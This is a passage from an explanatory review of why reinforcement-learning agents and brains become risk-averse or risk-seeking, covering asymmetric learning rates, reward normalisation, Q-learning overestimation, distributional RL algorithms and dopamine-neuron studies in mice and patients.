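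Sampling also limits what reinforcement learning can teach a language model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models that learned a puzzle game by imitating a Bayesian player and then went through reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning made a model stubborn depended on how often the right action had succeeded beforehand and how much experience the model got. The experiment measured how the models weighed prior beliefs against evidence, not their attitude to gambles, but an action that rarely succeeds early on is at a similar disadvantage in both settings.

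### Curved reward coding

An agent can sample every option equally and still avoid or seek risk if it learns from a curved version of the reward, in which 40 counts for more or less than twice as much as 20. Economists have long explained risk aversion in this way. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to learning, using a curve that neuroscientists first proposed for cells in the visual system. The agent converts each reward R into

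U(R) = R² / (σ² + R²)

and then learns from U(R) with a single learning rate. This conversion is a form of divisive normalisation, in which a signal is divided by a quantity that grows with the signal itself. U rises slowly for small rewards, then faster, and finally levels off near 1. The constant σ is the reward at which U reaches one half.

The same curve can produce either risk attitude. Take a choice between a sure 20 and an even chance of 0 or 40:

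| | σ = 20 | σ = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of the sure 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Learned value of the gamble | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Certainty equivalent of the gamble | 16.3 | 25.6 |
| Preferred option | Sure 20 | Gamble |

The agent is indifferent at a σ of about 28. Its prediction errors are also asymmetric, although its learning rate is symmetric. With σ = 60, an agent that expects 20 has a prediction error of +0.21 if it receives 40 but only −0.10 if it receives nothing. With σ = 20, the errors are +0.30 and −0.50.

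Louie simulated 50 agents with different values of σ, each making 1,000 choices between these two options. Agents with a higher σ were less risk-averse (correlation −0.89). Louie then fitted the two-rate model to their choices as if the agents had learned from the rewards at face value. The model fitted well and gave the risk-averse agents a higher learning rate for negative prediction errors, though every agent had used a single rate. So a good fit doesn't show that a learner has two rates.

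The two explanations make different predictions when the stakes change. An asymmetric learner has the same risk attitude at any scale, but a normalising agent becomes more cautious as rewards grow. With σ = 60, the normalising agent prefers the gamble to a sure 20, but it would choose a sure 60 over an even chance of 0 or 120. Louie notes that some studies of human choice have found more risk aversion at higher stakes, but that researchers had not yet tested the prediction in tasks where people learn the payoffs from experience.

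An experimenter can also look for the curve directly, without gambles. The agent values a sure 40 about three times as much as a sure 20 when σ = 60, but only 1.6 times as much when σ = 20. The sure 40 cents in the brain-scanner experiment served this purpose.

*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that divisive normalisation gives a poor account of how people represent value while they learn, with little evidence of it in the brain's valuation regions. This weakens Louie's model as a description of people, but other curves could also distort rewards, so the warning about fitting two learning rates would still apply.

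### The highest and lowest of noisy estimates

In tasks with several steps, the algorithm can add a bias. Q-learning values each situation by the highest of its estimates for the available actions. That highest estimate is likely to be too high if the estimates contain random errors, even if each one is right on average.

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. At least one estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages +0.5. This overestimate usually grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate with m equally good actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is one third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. The agent then uses the inflated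 value to update its estimates for the situations that led to this choice, so the error spreads backwards through the task.

This can look like a taste for risk. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.4 or enter a room with two slot machines, each of which pays +1 or −1 with equal chances. If it has tried each machine once and values the room by the better result, then three times out of four it values the room at 1 and goes in, although the room is worth 0 on average. With payoffs of +10 or −10, the average overestimate would be ten times as large. With only one machine, there would be no average bias.

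Such errors can also arise without random rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network, on Atari video games that contained no randomness. DQN still overestimated its future scores, sometimes vastly, because the network was inaccurate. In two games with extreme overestimates, the agent's actual scores fell when the overestimation began. Such an agent may therefore favour options whose values it estimates badly, even when their outcomes are certain.

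Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt had proposed earlier, keeps two sets of value estimates. It picks an action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that the first set overestimates by chance is no more likely to be overestimated by the second. Double DQN adapts this idea to neural networks by using an older copy of the network as the second set. It gave more accurate values and higher scores on several games, but the older copy shares many of the current network's errors, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

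Some later algorithms go further and use the lower of two estimates. TD3, a widely used method for continuous actions such as robot joint movements, trains two value networks and updates both towards the smaller of their predictions. The table applies each rule to the example with two worthless actions, where each estimate is off by +1 or −1 and the errors in the two sets of estimates are independent.

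| How the agent values the situation | Average value (truth: 0) |
|---|---|
| Takes the highest estimate from one set | +0.5 |
| Picks with one set, takes the value from the other | 0 |
| Picks with one set, takes the lower of the two values | −0.25 |

With only one action, the lower of the two estimates averages −0.5, so the correction can cause pessimism even when there is no overestimation. This pessimism grows with the size of the errors, so it tends to penalise actions with erratic returns more than those with predictable ones. The agent may therefore learn to avoid risk, even though its designer only meant to make its value estimates more accurate.

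Other parts of training can also shift an agent's risk attitude. Delétang and colleagues trained five neural-network agents with different settings of their risk parameter to choose between sure payments and gambles. The agent with the neutral setting should have been indifferent between options with the same average payoff, but it was slightly risk-averse.

### How these causes differ from asymmetric learning

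An asymmetric learner misjudges gambles even if it sees every outcome, receives rewards at face value and has precise estimates, because those estimates settle on the wrong value. Each of the other causes requires at least one of these conditions to fail.

| Cause of the risk attitude | If the agent sees the outcomes of options it declines | Value of a sure 40 compared with a sure 20 | If random errors in the estimates vanish |
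|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric learning | Bias remains | Twice as high | Bias remains |
| Hot stove effect | Bias disappears | Twice as high | Bias disappears |
| Curved reward coding | Bias remains | Usually not twice as high | Bias remains |
| Highest or lowest of noisy estimates | Bias remains | Twice as high | Bias disappears |

These differences are clear only when one cause acts alone. In people, perseverance can also produce choices that resemble the effect of unequal learning rates. Causes can also cancel each other. The softmax agent with α+ = 0.23 and α− = 0.17 picks the coin 51% of the time and looks neutral. Its optimism shows only when it sees every flip, and it then picks the coin 58% of the time. To separate the causes, a test therefore has to vary the information, the stakes and the amount of experience independently.

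## What if an agent learns many estimates, some optimistic and some pessimistic?

An agent can run many asymmetric learners at once, each with its own asymmetry level. Together, their estimates describe the range of returns an action might bring. Whether the agent is optimistic or pessimistic depends on how it combines those estimates when it chooses an action.

Suppose a machine pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise pays nothing. Learners with τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 settle near 3.6, 10 and 25, where 10 is the true average. If the machine instead paid 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, its average would still be 10, but the learners would settle on 5, 10 and 15. If it always paid 10, all three would settle on 10. An agent with one unbiased learner would value the machine at 10 in all three cases and could not tell them apart.

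Researchers call this approach distributional reinforcement learning. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, give the example of a computer-controlled figure jumping over a gap, which will either land safely or fall. The average of the two returns describes neither outcome. They also report signs of a similar range of predictions in dopamine neurons.

### Expectiles and quantiles

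The three learners above respond to the size of each prediction error, so they settle on expectiles. Many distributional algorithms use a rule that depends only on the error's sign. The learner raises the estimate by ατ after a higher outcome and lowers it by α(1 − τ) after a lower one. With α = 1 and τ = 0.75, the estimate goes up by 0.75 or down by 0.25, however large the error. It stops drifting at the 0.75 quantile, where three quarters of outcomes fall below it and downward steps are therefore three times as common as upward ones.

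Quantiles are much less sensitive to extreme outcomes than expectiles are. If a machine pays 0, 50 or 100 with equal probability, its 0.5 quantile and 0.5 expectile are both 50. If the top prize rises to 1,000, the quantile stays at 50 but the expectile rises to 350.

Quantile estimates can miss large prizes when they are rare. For the machine that pays 100 one time in ten, the quantiles at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all 0. With ten learners at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, nine settle on 0 and one on 100, so their average is the correct 10. But if the prize is 10,000 and comes one time in a thousand, even 200 evenly spaced learners all settle on 0, because the highest is at level 0.9975.

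Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which this weakness leads to the wrong choice. One action has a reward that averages 1 and is occasionally very high. The other has a reward that averages 0.85 and is occasionally very low. An agent that averages three evenly spaced quantiles values the first action at about 0.89 and the second at about 0.96, so it picks the worse one. An agent that uses too few quantiles can therefore undervalue long shots and overlook rare disasters, even though its designer meant it to be risk-neutral.

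### The quantile method step by step

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, added quantile learners to DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, learns to play Atari video games as follows:

1. The network takes the current screen as its input and outputs 200 estimates for each possible action, one for each of 200 evenly spaced quantile levels.
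2. The agent takes an action and receives a reward and a new screen.
3. For each action available on the new screen, the agent averages the 200 estimates. It selects the action with the highest average.
4. It discounts each of the selected action's 200 estimates and adds the reward, which gives 200 targets.
5. It compares each of the 200 estimates for the original action with each target, which gives 40,000 prediction errors. For an estimate at level τ, positive errors have a weight of τ and negative errors a weight of 1 − τ.
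6. It adjusts the network to make the weighted errors smaller.

Suppose two learners, at levels 0.25 and 0.75, have current estimates of 40 and 60, and the targets are 10 and 100. Each learner has one target above its estimate and one below. The lower learner gives the negative error three times the weight of the positive one, so its estimate falls. The upper learner does the reverse, so its estimate rises. The two estimates move apart until they reach 10 and 100.

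The best-scoring version of QR-DQN compromises between expectiles and quantiles by using the size of errors smaller than 1 but only the sign of larger ones. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 211% of a human baseline, compared with 199% for the version with pure quantiles, 178% for an earlier distributional algorithm called C51, and 79% for DQN. C51 learns the probability of each return in a set fixed in advance, so its designers had to know the range of returns beforehand. QR-DQN avoids this by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns.

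### Why expectiles are harder to use over several steps

In step 4, QR-DQN treats its estimates as if they were equally likely returns, which is reasonable for evenly spaced quantiles. Rowland and colleagues proved that the resulting estimates are not always exact, but the error shrinks as the number of quantiles grows.

The same shortcut fails with expectiles. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to reach the machine that pays 100 one time in ten, with no rewards on the way and no discounting. The correct expectiles are 3.6, 10 and 25 at every point in the corridor. But if the agent treats them as equally likely returns, its estimates settle on 9.1, 12.9 and 17.7 one step before the machine, and on 11.6, 13.2 and 15.0 two steps before it. The spread soon vanishes, and the middle estimate is about 13 instead of 10.

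Rowland and colleagues observed this collapse in simulations. To prevent it, their agent finds a set of possible returns whose expectiles match the stored estimates, then learns from those returns. On the 57 Atari games, their agent with 11 expectiles had a higher mean score than both QR-DQN with 200 quantiles and an agent that used the faulty shortcut with 201 expectiles. However, they trained each agent only three times.

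Alternatively, each learner could use only its own estimate of what comes next. The estimates in the corridor would then stay correct, but over a series of gambles each learner's bias would compound, as in the ten-bet example.

### How the agent combines its estimates

Half of QR-DQN's 200 estimates are for the lower part of the return distribution and half are for the upper part. The algorithm is still risk-neutral by design, because it chooses the action whose estimates have the highest average, and that average is close to the true average return. The extra estimates can still improve its play because, as Dabney and Kurth-Nelson explain, predicting the whole distribution gives the network a richer signal to learn from.

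A plain average of expectiles, by contrast, is not neutral. The estimates 3.6, 10 and 25 average 12.9, so an agent that used this average would overvalue the long shot. For a machine that pays 100 nine times in ten, the estimates 75, 90 and 96.4 average 87.1, so the same agent would undervalue a nearly certain prize. The agent can avoid both mistakes by using only the estimate at 0.5, which is the mean.

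A designer can give an agent a risk attitude by weighting some parts of the distribution more heavily than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a separate step in which a second rule converts the learned distribution into a single score.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) made this second rule easy to change. Its network takes a level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. To value an action, the agent draws 32 random levels and averages their quantiles. If it draws the levels evenly from the whole range, it is risk-neutral. If it draws them only from 0 to 0.1, it values each action by the average of its worst 10% of returns, called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

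Other rules give more weight to one end of the distribution without ignoring the rest. Dabney and colleagues consider a formula for which one setting is equivalent to playing a gamble twice and keeping the worse result, and the opposite setting to keeping the better one. The table applies these rules to three options with the same average.

| How the agent draws quantile levels | Sure 10 | 20 half the time | 100 one time in ten |
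|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| As if keeping the worse of two results | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| As if keeping the better of two results | 10 | 15 | 19 |

All three rows use the same learned distributions, so an agent could switch from avoiding the long shot to preferring it without learning anything new about the machine.

Dabney and colleagues tested several rules on six Atari games and measured the ordinary average score. Two risk-averse rules did much better than the neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious one, which used only the worst 10% of returns, did somewhat worse on two other games. A risk-seeking rule did significantly worse than the neutral one on three of the six. They didn't know why caution helped, but suggested that it may keep the player alive longer, which in many games leads to more points.

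These results show that the rule affects performance, but they don't show how much risk the agents took. The agents also used the rule during training to select the next action when computing their targets, so they differed in what they had learned as well as in how they chose actions.

Recent applications also separate the estimates from the risk rule. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns quantiles for a spacecraft that inspects several targets, and computes a risk-adjusted score directly from them. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) represents risk preferences as weights on the quantiles and trains a navigation agent with many different preferences.

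### Risk at each step and risk overall

A cautious rule at each step doesn't necessarily produce the best cautious plan for the whole task. Suppose an agent scores its options by ignoring the best quarter of possible returns and averaging the rest. It first flips a coin for 0 or 100, and can then take a second bet that wins 50 or loses 30 with equal chances. The second bet alone scores about −3, so an agent that applies the rule at each step always declines it and ends with 0 or 100, which scores about 33. Taking the second bet only after getting 0 would raise the score to 40.

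The agent would do better by its own standard if it took the second bet only after losing the first flip. Its total would then be −30 or 50 after a loss and 100 after a win, for a score of 40. After a loss, both results of the second bet are among the worst three quarters of totals, so both count in full and the bet gains 10 on average. After a win, the agent would ignore the good result because it would fall in the best quarter.

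To follow this plan, the agent has to remember the rewards it has already received. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that the best risk-sensitive policy may depend on the agent's whole history, while a risk-neutral agent can typically decide from its current situation alone. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives the agent a running total of its past rewards and proves that the agent can then get as close as desired to the best possible CVaR for the whole task.

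Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the way an agent discounts future rewards also affects which policy it learns, although researchers often treat the discount as just a technical setting. Their method lets designers set the discounting and the risk measure separately.

### Algorithms that lean one way on purpose

Some algorithms favour low or high estimates for reasons unrelated to any desired risk attitude. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) introduces TQC, an algorithm meant to correct the overestimation that occurs when an agent favours the highest of several noisy estimates. TQC trains five networks that each produce 25 quantile estimates. To compute a learning target, it pools the 125 estimates of the return from the next state and discards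 the highest ones, typically about 8%.

This correction also penalises real variation. If the estimates were already accurate, discarding the top 8% would leave a sure 10 unchanged, but it would reduce the value of a 50% chance of 20 from 10 to 9.1 and that of a 10% chance of 100 from 10 to 2.2. TQC uses all its estimates when it improves its policy, but those estimates still reflect the earlier cuts, so the agent can end up avoiding long shots that lie further ahead.

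TQC outperformed the leading alternatives on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, by 25% on the hardest one. For each task, Kuznetsov and colleagues chose how many estimates to discard. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that the best number varies between tasks. The tests measured how well the robots moved, not how they chose between gambles, so they don't show how risk-averse the correction made the robots.

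Other algorithms lean towards optimism so that the agent explores, but the agent can still be risk-averse. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) describes an agent that moves a little probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one before it applies its risk rule. For example, it might treat a 10% chance of 100 as a 20% chance. If its risk rule valued a gamble at the average of the worse of two draws, this would raise the value from 1 to 4, still far below the gamble's true average of 10. The optimism accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the odds, while the risk rule accounts for randomness that would remain even if it knew them exactly.

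Pessimism can sometimes be better for exploration than optimism. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz (2022) tested agents in six simulated safety tasks and found that moderately pessimistic training improved exploration. The training gave more weight to episodes in which the agent had done badly, so the agent kept working on its weaknesses. In tasks without a limit on costs, this training could both reduce costs and increase total reward.

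### Mistaking luck for skill

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent should improve on the recorded behaviour, but its estimates for actions missing from the recordings are unreliable. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use an upper expectile to avoid this problem. Their method estimates how good the better recorded actions are, instead of searching all possible actions for the highest value.

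A simple version of this idea can seriously overestimate how well the agent can do when payouts depend on luck. Suppose the data contain two actions equally often. One always pays 20, and the other pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The agent does best on average by taking the sure 20. But the 0.9 expectile of all the recorded payouts is about 39, because a lucky 100 looks the same as the result of an excellent action. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches 100. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows in a general derivation that this simple version takes its expectile over both the choice of action and the randomness that follows.

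Implicit Q-learning separates the two with a second set of estimates. It first learns the average return of each action, which is 20 for the first and 10 for the second. It then takes the 0.9 expectile of these averages, which is 19. As τ approaches 1, this estimate approaches 20, the value of the best recorded action. The estimate is therefore optimistic about which action the agent will choose, but not about the random outcome of that action. A high τ doesn't necessarily mean that the trained agent will seek risk.

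This protection depends on accurate averages. If the data contain only one example of an action and it happened to yield a reward of 100, the network has to learn from similar examples that this was luck. τ also has to be set carefully. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as a typical value, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting it too high reduced the total score by 16.2%.

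An offline algorithm can also be pessimistic. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) adds simulated experience from a learned model of the environment to the recorded data. It uses expectiles below 0.5, which makes the agent more cautious about returns the model may have exaggerated.

### Does the two-rate rule work in large networks?

Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, criticises the two-rate rule as "not theoretically-grounded" and questions whether it works as a practical algorithm. The proposed replacement starts from a different way of describing the agent's goal. Instead of maximising reward directly, the agent estimates the probability that its future is optimal, which rises exponentially with the return. This leads to an update proportional to

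(exp(βδ) − 1)/β

where δ is the prediction error. The learner is optimistic if β is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. At β = 1, an error of +1 has an effect of 1.72 and an error of −1 has an effect of −0.63. As β approaches zero, the effect approaches the error itself. Unlike the two-rate rule, this curve has no kink at zero. With a fixed β and normally distributed payoffs, a learner settles on the same value as under Delétang and colleagues' rule.

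DROP trains nine such learners, from pessimistic to optimistic, and updates its policy using the median of their transformed errors. Kobayashi notes that the median may favour optimism or pessimism depending on the situation, so nobody sets this agent's risk attitude directly.

Kobayashi compared five methods on six simulated walking and running tasks, with 12 training runs each. An agent with only an optimistic learner did well on a task where robots tended to get stuck standing still, and one with only a pessimistic learner did well on a task where they tended to fall over. DROP was the only method that succeeded on all six. A version with nine two-rate learners generally did poorly, and in some tasks its prediction errors did not shrink towards zero, which Kobayashi attributes to the kink.

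The comparison favours DROP somewhat, because Kobayashi chose the number of learners and their range of optimism to suit DROP and then used the same settings for the two-rate version. Kobayashi argues that these settings can't explain such a complete failure. But Rowland and colleagues' expectile agent weights positive and negative errors differently in the same way, and it performed well on Atari. The failure may therefore come from how the two-rate version combined its learners, or from the tasks, rather than from the two-rate rule.

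The theoretical criticism is also too broad, because Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that the rule converges, and the rule is linked to disappointment aversion. But the proof doesn't cover large neural networks, so Kobayashi's doubts about stability there remain reasonable.

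## Does the dopamine system learn asymmetrically?

Some dopamine neurons respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones, but in healthy mice the two groups nearly balance. Evidence that the whole system can become unbalanced, and that this changes how much risk an animal or person takes, comes mainly from studies of diseases, drugs and brain lesions. This evidence also depends more heavily on models.

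### Bursts, dips and two kinds of cell

Dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area (VTA). They release dopamine into the striatum, a larger structure that helps select actions. At rest they fire roughly two to eight times a second. An unexpected reward produces a brief burst of firing, and a missing or disappointing one produces a dip below the resting rate. A fully expected reward has little effect. Prediction errors follow the same pattern, so the standard theory holds that the bursts and dips train the striatum to predict reward.

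Most neurons in the striatum belong to one of two classes, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. D1 cells promote an action and D2 cells suppress it. In the usual account, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility* (2026) summarises, dopamine bursts strengthen the connections that favour the chosen action and dopamine dips strengthen the connections that oppose it. Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, turn this account into a learning rule in which the value of a cue is the strength of its D1 connections minus the strength of its D2 connections. Bursts increase the D1 strength at rate α+, and dips increase the D2 strength at rate α−. Because the two learning rates belong to different cells, anything that affects one class more than the other makes learning asymmetric.

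D2 receptors bind dopamine much more tightly than D1 receptors do, which helps explain this division of labour. At a background concentration of 100 nanomolar, the upper end of the normal range, dopamine occupies about 91% of D2 receptors but only 9% of D1 receptors. A burst can therefore fill many empty D1 receptors, while a dip mainly empties D2 receptors.

The biology is more complicated than this account. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that the D2 rule, taken alone, reinforces the patterns of activity that led to bad outcomes, which would prevent learning. In the paper's model, the brain solves this problem by activating both the D1 cells that promote an action and the D2 cells that suppress it after the animal has selected that action. Recordings from the striatum support this prediction. In *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus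 discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that as mice learned which cue brought a reward, their D1 cells became more selective in step with their behaviour. D2 cells changed only modestly, and their changes did not track behaviour. *Nucleus accumbens DRD2 receptor agonism attenuates escape behavior* (2026) notes growing evidence against a simple split between D1 cells for reward and D2 cells for punishment, but says the split still fits findings from Parkinson's disease.

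### Learning with too little dopamine

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and medication partly makes up for the loss. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly used this in *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004) to test whether dopamine affects learning from good and bad outcomes differently. They recruited 30 patients and 19 healthy older adults. *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* (2017) describes the task. Participants repeatedly saw two unfamiliar symbols and picked one. In the easiest pair, symbol A was correct 80% of the time and symbol B 20% of the time. In two other pairs, the percentages were 70 and 30, and 60 and 40.

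A person who reliably picks A over B may have learned that A is good, that B is bad, or both. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers then paired A and B with other symbols. Patients off medication were better at avoiding B than at choosing A, and patients on medication showed the opposite bias. Frank and colleagues had predicted this from a computer model with separate pathways for promoting and suppressing actions. With too little dopamine, the bursts that follow good outcomes are too weak to teach much, but the dips that follow bad outcomes still produce learning. Medication restores learning from good outcomes, but it may also prevent dopamine from dipping after bad ones.

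The experiment shows an asymmetry in behaviour but doesn't isolate the learning rates, because medication might also change how people use what they have learned. The wider evidence on medication is limited. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson’s disease and its relationship with dopamine state* pooled four studies that compared the same patients on and off medication and found no significant difference in reinforcement learning. Four studies are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and an overall learning score could hide opposite changes in learning from good and bad outcomes.

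### Neurons that disagree about the same reward

Frank and colleagues' model treats dopamine as a single teaching signal. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), asked whether dopamine neurons instead resemble the set of optimistic and pessimistic learners in distributional reinforcement learning. They reanalysed recordings from the VTA of mice. The original experimenters had made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light to distinguish them from neighbouring cells.

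In the main task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, chosen at random: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. If a learner treats the volume of each drop as its reward, its estimate settles at 5.6 microlitres for τ = 0.5, 3.2 for τ = 0.25 and 9.0 for τ = 0.75. A drop of 5 microlitres is then more than the pessimistic learner (τ = 0.25) expects and less than the optimistic one (τ = 0.75) expects. The standard theory predicts that all dopamine neurons switch from dips to bursts at about the same drop size, while the distributional theory predicts that each neuron has its own switching size, which Dabney and colleagues call its reversal point.

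The 40 recorded neurons had very different reversal points. Some switched between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. When the researchers randomly split each neuron's data in half, the reversal point from one half predicted the reversal point from the other (R = 0.58, P = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), so the differences were not just noise. The analysis excluded the first 200 milliseconds after each drop, when the neurons briefly fired more regardless of the drop's size.

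In another task, five different mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a fixed amount of water. For a learner with τ = 0.75, the value of the 50% odour lies about 70% of the way from the value of the 10% odour to that of the 90% odour. For a learner with τ = 0.25, it lies about 30% of the way. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic about the 50% odour and 9 significantly pessimistic. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total. The researchers found a similar mixture in nearby neurons that use the transmitter GABA and probably supply the predictions from which dopamine neurons compute their errors.

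These results show that the neurons' predictions differ, but they don't explain why. If the cause is asymmetric learning, a neuron with a high reversal point should also respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones. The researchers therefore measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed with drop size above and below its reversal point, and used these slopes as α+ and α−. Neurons with a higher τ did have higher reversal points. Because neurons from different mice might differ for other reasons, the researchers repeated each test on the mouse with the most recorded neurons.

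| Test | All mice | Mouse with the most neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Burst after 5 microlitres | 13 of 40 neurons | 6 of 16 |
| Dip after 5 microlitres | 10 of 40 | 5 of 16 |
| Optimistic about the 50% odour | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 |
| Pessimistic about the 50% odour | 9 of 31 | 5 of 17 |
| Neurons differ in τ | P = 4 × 10⁻⁷ | P = 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Higher τ goes with a higher reversal point | P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | P = 0.002 |

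Finally, the researchers tried to work out from the neurons alone which rewards the mice expected. They treated each reversal point as the expectile at that neuron's τ and searched by computer for the reward distribution that best fitted them all. The result reproduced several peaks of the real distribution. The method also worked on simulated neurons with varied asymmetry, but not on simulated neurons with equal learning rates.

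Dabney and colleagues found strong asymmetry in individual neurons, but the average τ across all the neurons was 0.48. A single learner with that asymmetry level would value a coin flip for 0 or 100 at 48, so it would be almost risk-neutral.

### Other explanations of the varied neurons

Dabney and colleagues recorded most of the neurons in different sessions, and a mouse may expect more water on some days than on others. To check whether this explained the differences between neurons, they counted licks at the water spout before the reward. Within a session, firing rose and fell with licking, but the optimistic neurons did not come from sessions with more licking. In one mouse, several neurons recorded at the same time also had different reversal points.

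Neurons could also differ because they carry information besides prediction errors. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that information about rewards and behaviour is spread unevenly across distinct groups of dopamine neurons. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that dopamine signals mix prediction errors with the intensity of a stimulus, in proportions that vary between regions. Suppose a neuron adds a small burst to its response to any drop of water, whatever the mouse expected. It will look pessimistic because it will switch from dips to bursts at a smaller drop. But if its response is otherwise a straight line, its slopes on either side of the reversal point will still be equal, so this wouldn't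 explain why reversal points correlate with asymmetry. Dabney and colleagues also tested more elaborate alternatives, and each failed to match some part of the data.

Romero Pinto and Uchida found the same link between asymmetry and reversal points in recordings from another set of mice. This replication is useful, although Uchida also co-authored the original paper. In monkeys, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports signs of distributional learning in the anterior cingulate cortex, where 94 of 240 neurons responded to prediction errors. It found little evidence in the other regions it examined, possibly because fewer neurons there responded to prediction errors.

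### Where the spread of rewards is stored

If dopamine neurons teach the striatum a whole distribution of possible rewards, the striatum should distinguish a sure reward from a gamble with the same average. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested this in mice that learned to associate odours with water. Two odours meant no water, two meant exactly 4 microlitres, and two meant either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the sure and the variable reward. Their facial movements, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two either, so differences in brain activity were unlikely to reflect movement or a preference.

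The researchers could use the activity of 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice to tell odours that predicted a fixed reward from odours that predicted a variable one. A computer program trained to tell one such pair of odours apart also worked on another pair, so the activity reflected the variability of the rewards and not just the smell. This information was spread across the population, however, and fewer individual neurons tracked variance than expected from differences between smells alone.

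Before training, they destroyed many of the dopamine connections to the striatum on one side of the brain in five mice. On that side, the distinction between sure and variable rewards weakened, but the distinction between water and no water remained. This supports the idea that the striatum uses dopamine to learn about the spread of rewards. Learning the average may still require dopamine, since some dopamine neurons survived and the intact side could have passed on what it had learned.

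Lowet and colleagues proposed that D1 cells represent the upper part of the reward distribution and D2 cells the lower part, with D2 activity falling as value rises. The expectiles of the three rewards show how to test this:

| Learner | No water | Sure 4 | 2 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (τ = 0.75) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Pessimistic (τ = 0.25) | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The variable reward is further from no water than the sure reward is for an optimistic learner, and closer for a pessimistic one. The researchers imaged 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells, using four mice for each cell type, and found the optimistic pattern in D1 cells and the pessimistic pattern in D2 cells.

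Experiments in other mice used light to switch D1 or D2 cells on or off while the animals waited for water. Silencing D2 cells, for instance, increased licking. The proposed model predicted the changes in licking across odours better than most alternatives, but a version based on quantiles did about as well. So the experiments support a division into upper and lower parts of the distribution more strongly than they support expectiles in particular. Licking measures how much water a mouse expects, and these mice never chose between a gamble and a sure reward.

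### A mutation that makes patients less cautious

DYT1 dystonia, a rare inherited disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, offers a more direct link to risky choices. In rodents with the human mutation, connections from the cortex to the striatum strengthen unusually easily and weaken too little, although dopamine signalling seems to be intact. If patients have the same defect, they should learn more from good surprises, relative to bad ones, than other people do.

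*DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* (Arkadir, Radulescu and colleagues, 2016) tested 13 people with DYT1 dystonia and 13 healthy people of the same age and sex. Participants learned by trial and error that three symbols always paid 0, 5 or 10 cents and that a fourth paid 0 or 10 cents with equal probability. Both groups learned to recognise the better symbol when one was clearly better. When they chose between the sure 5 cents and the gamble, patients gambled 44% of the time and healthy participants 25% of the time. Patients with more severe symptoms tended to gamble more (correlation 0.62).

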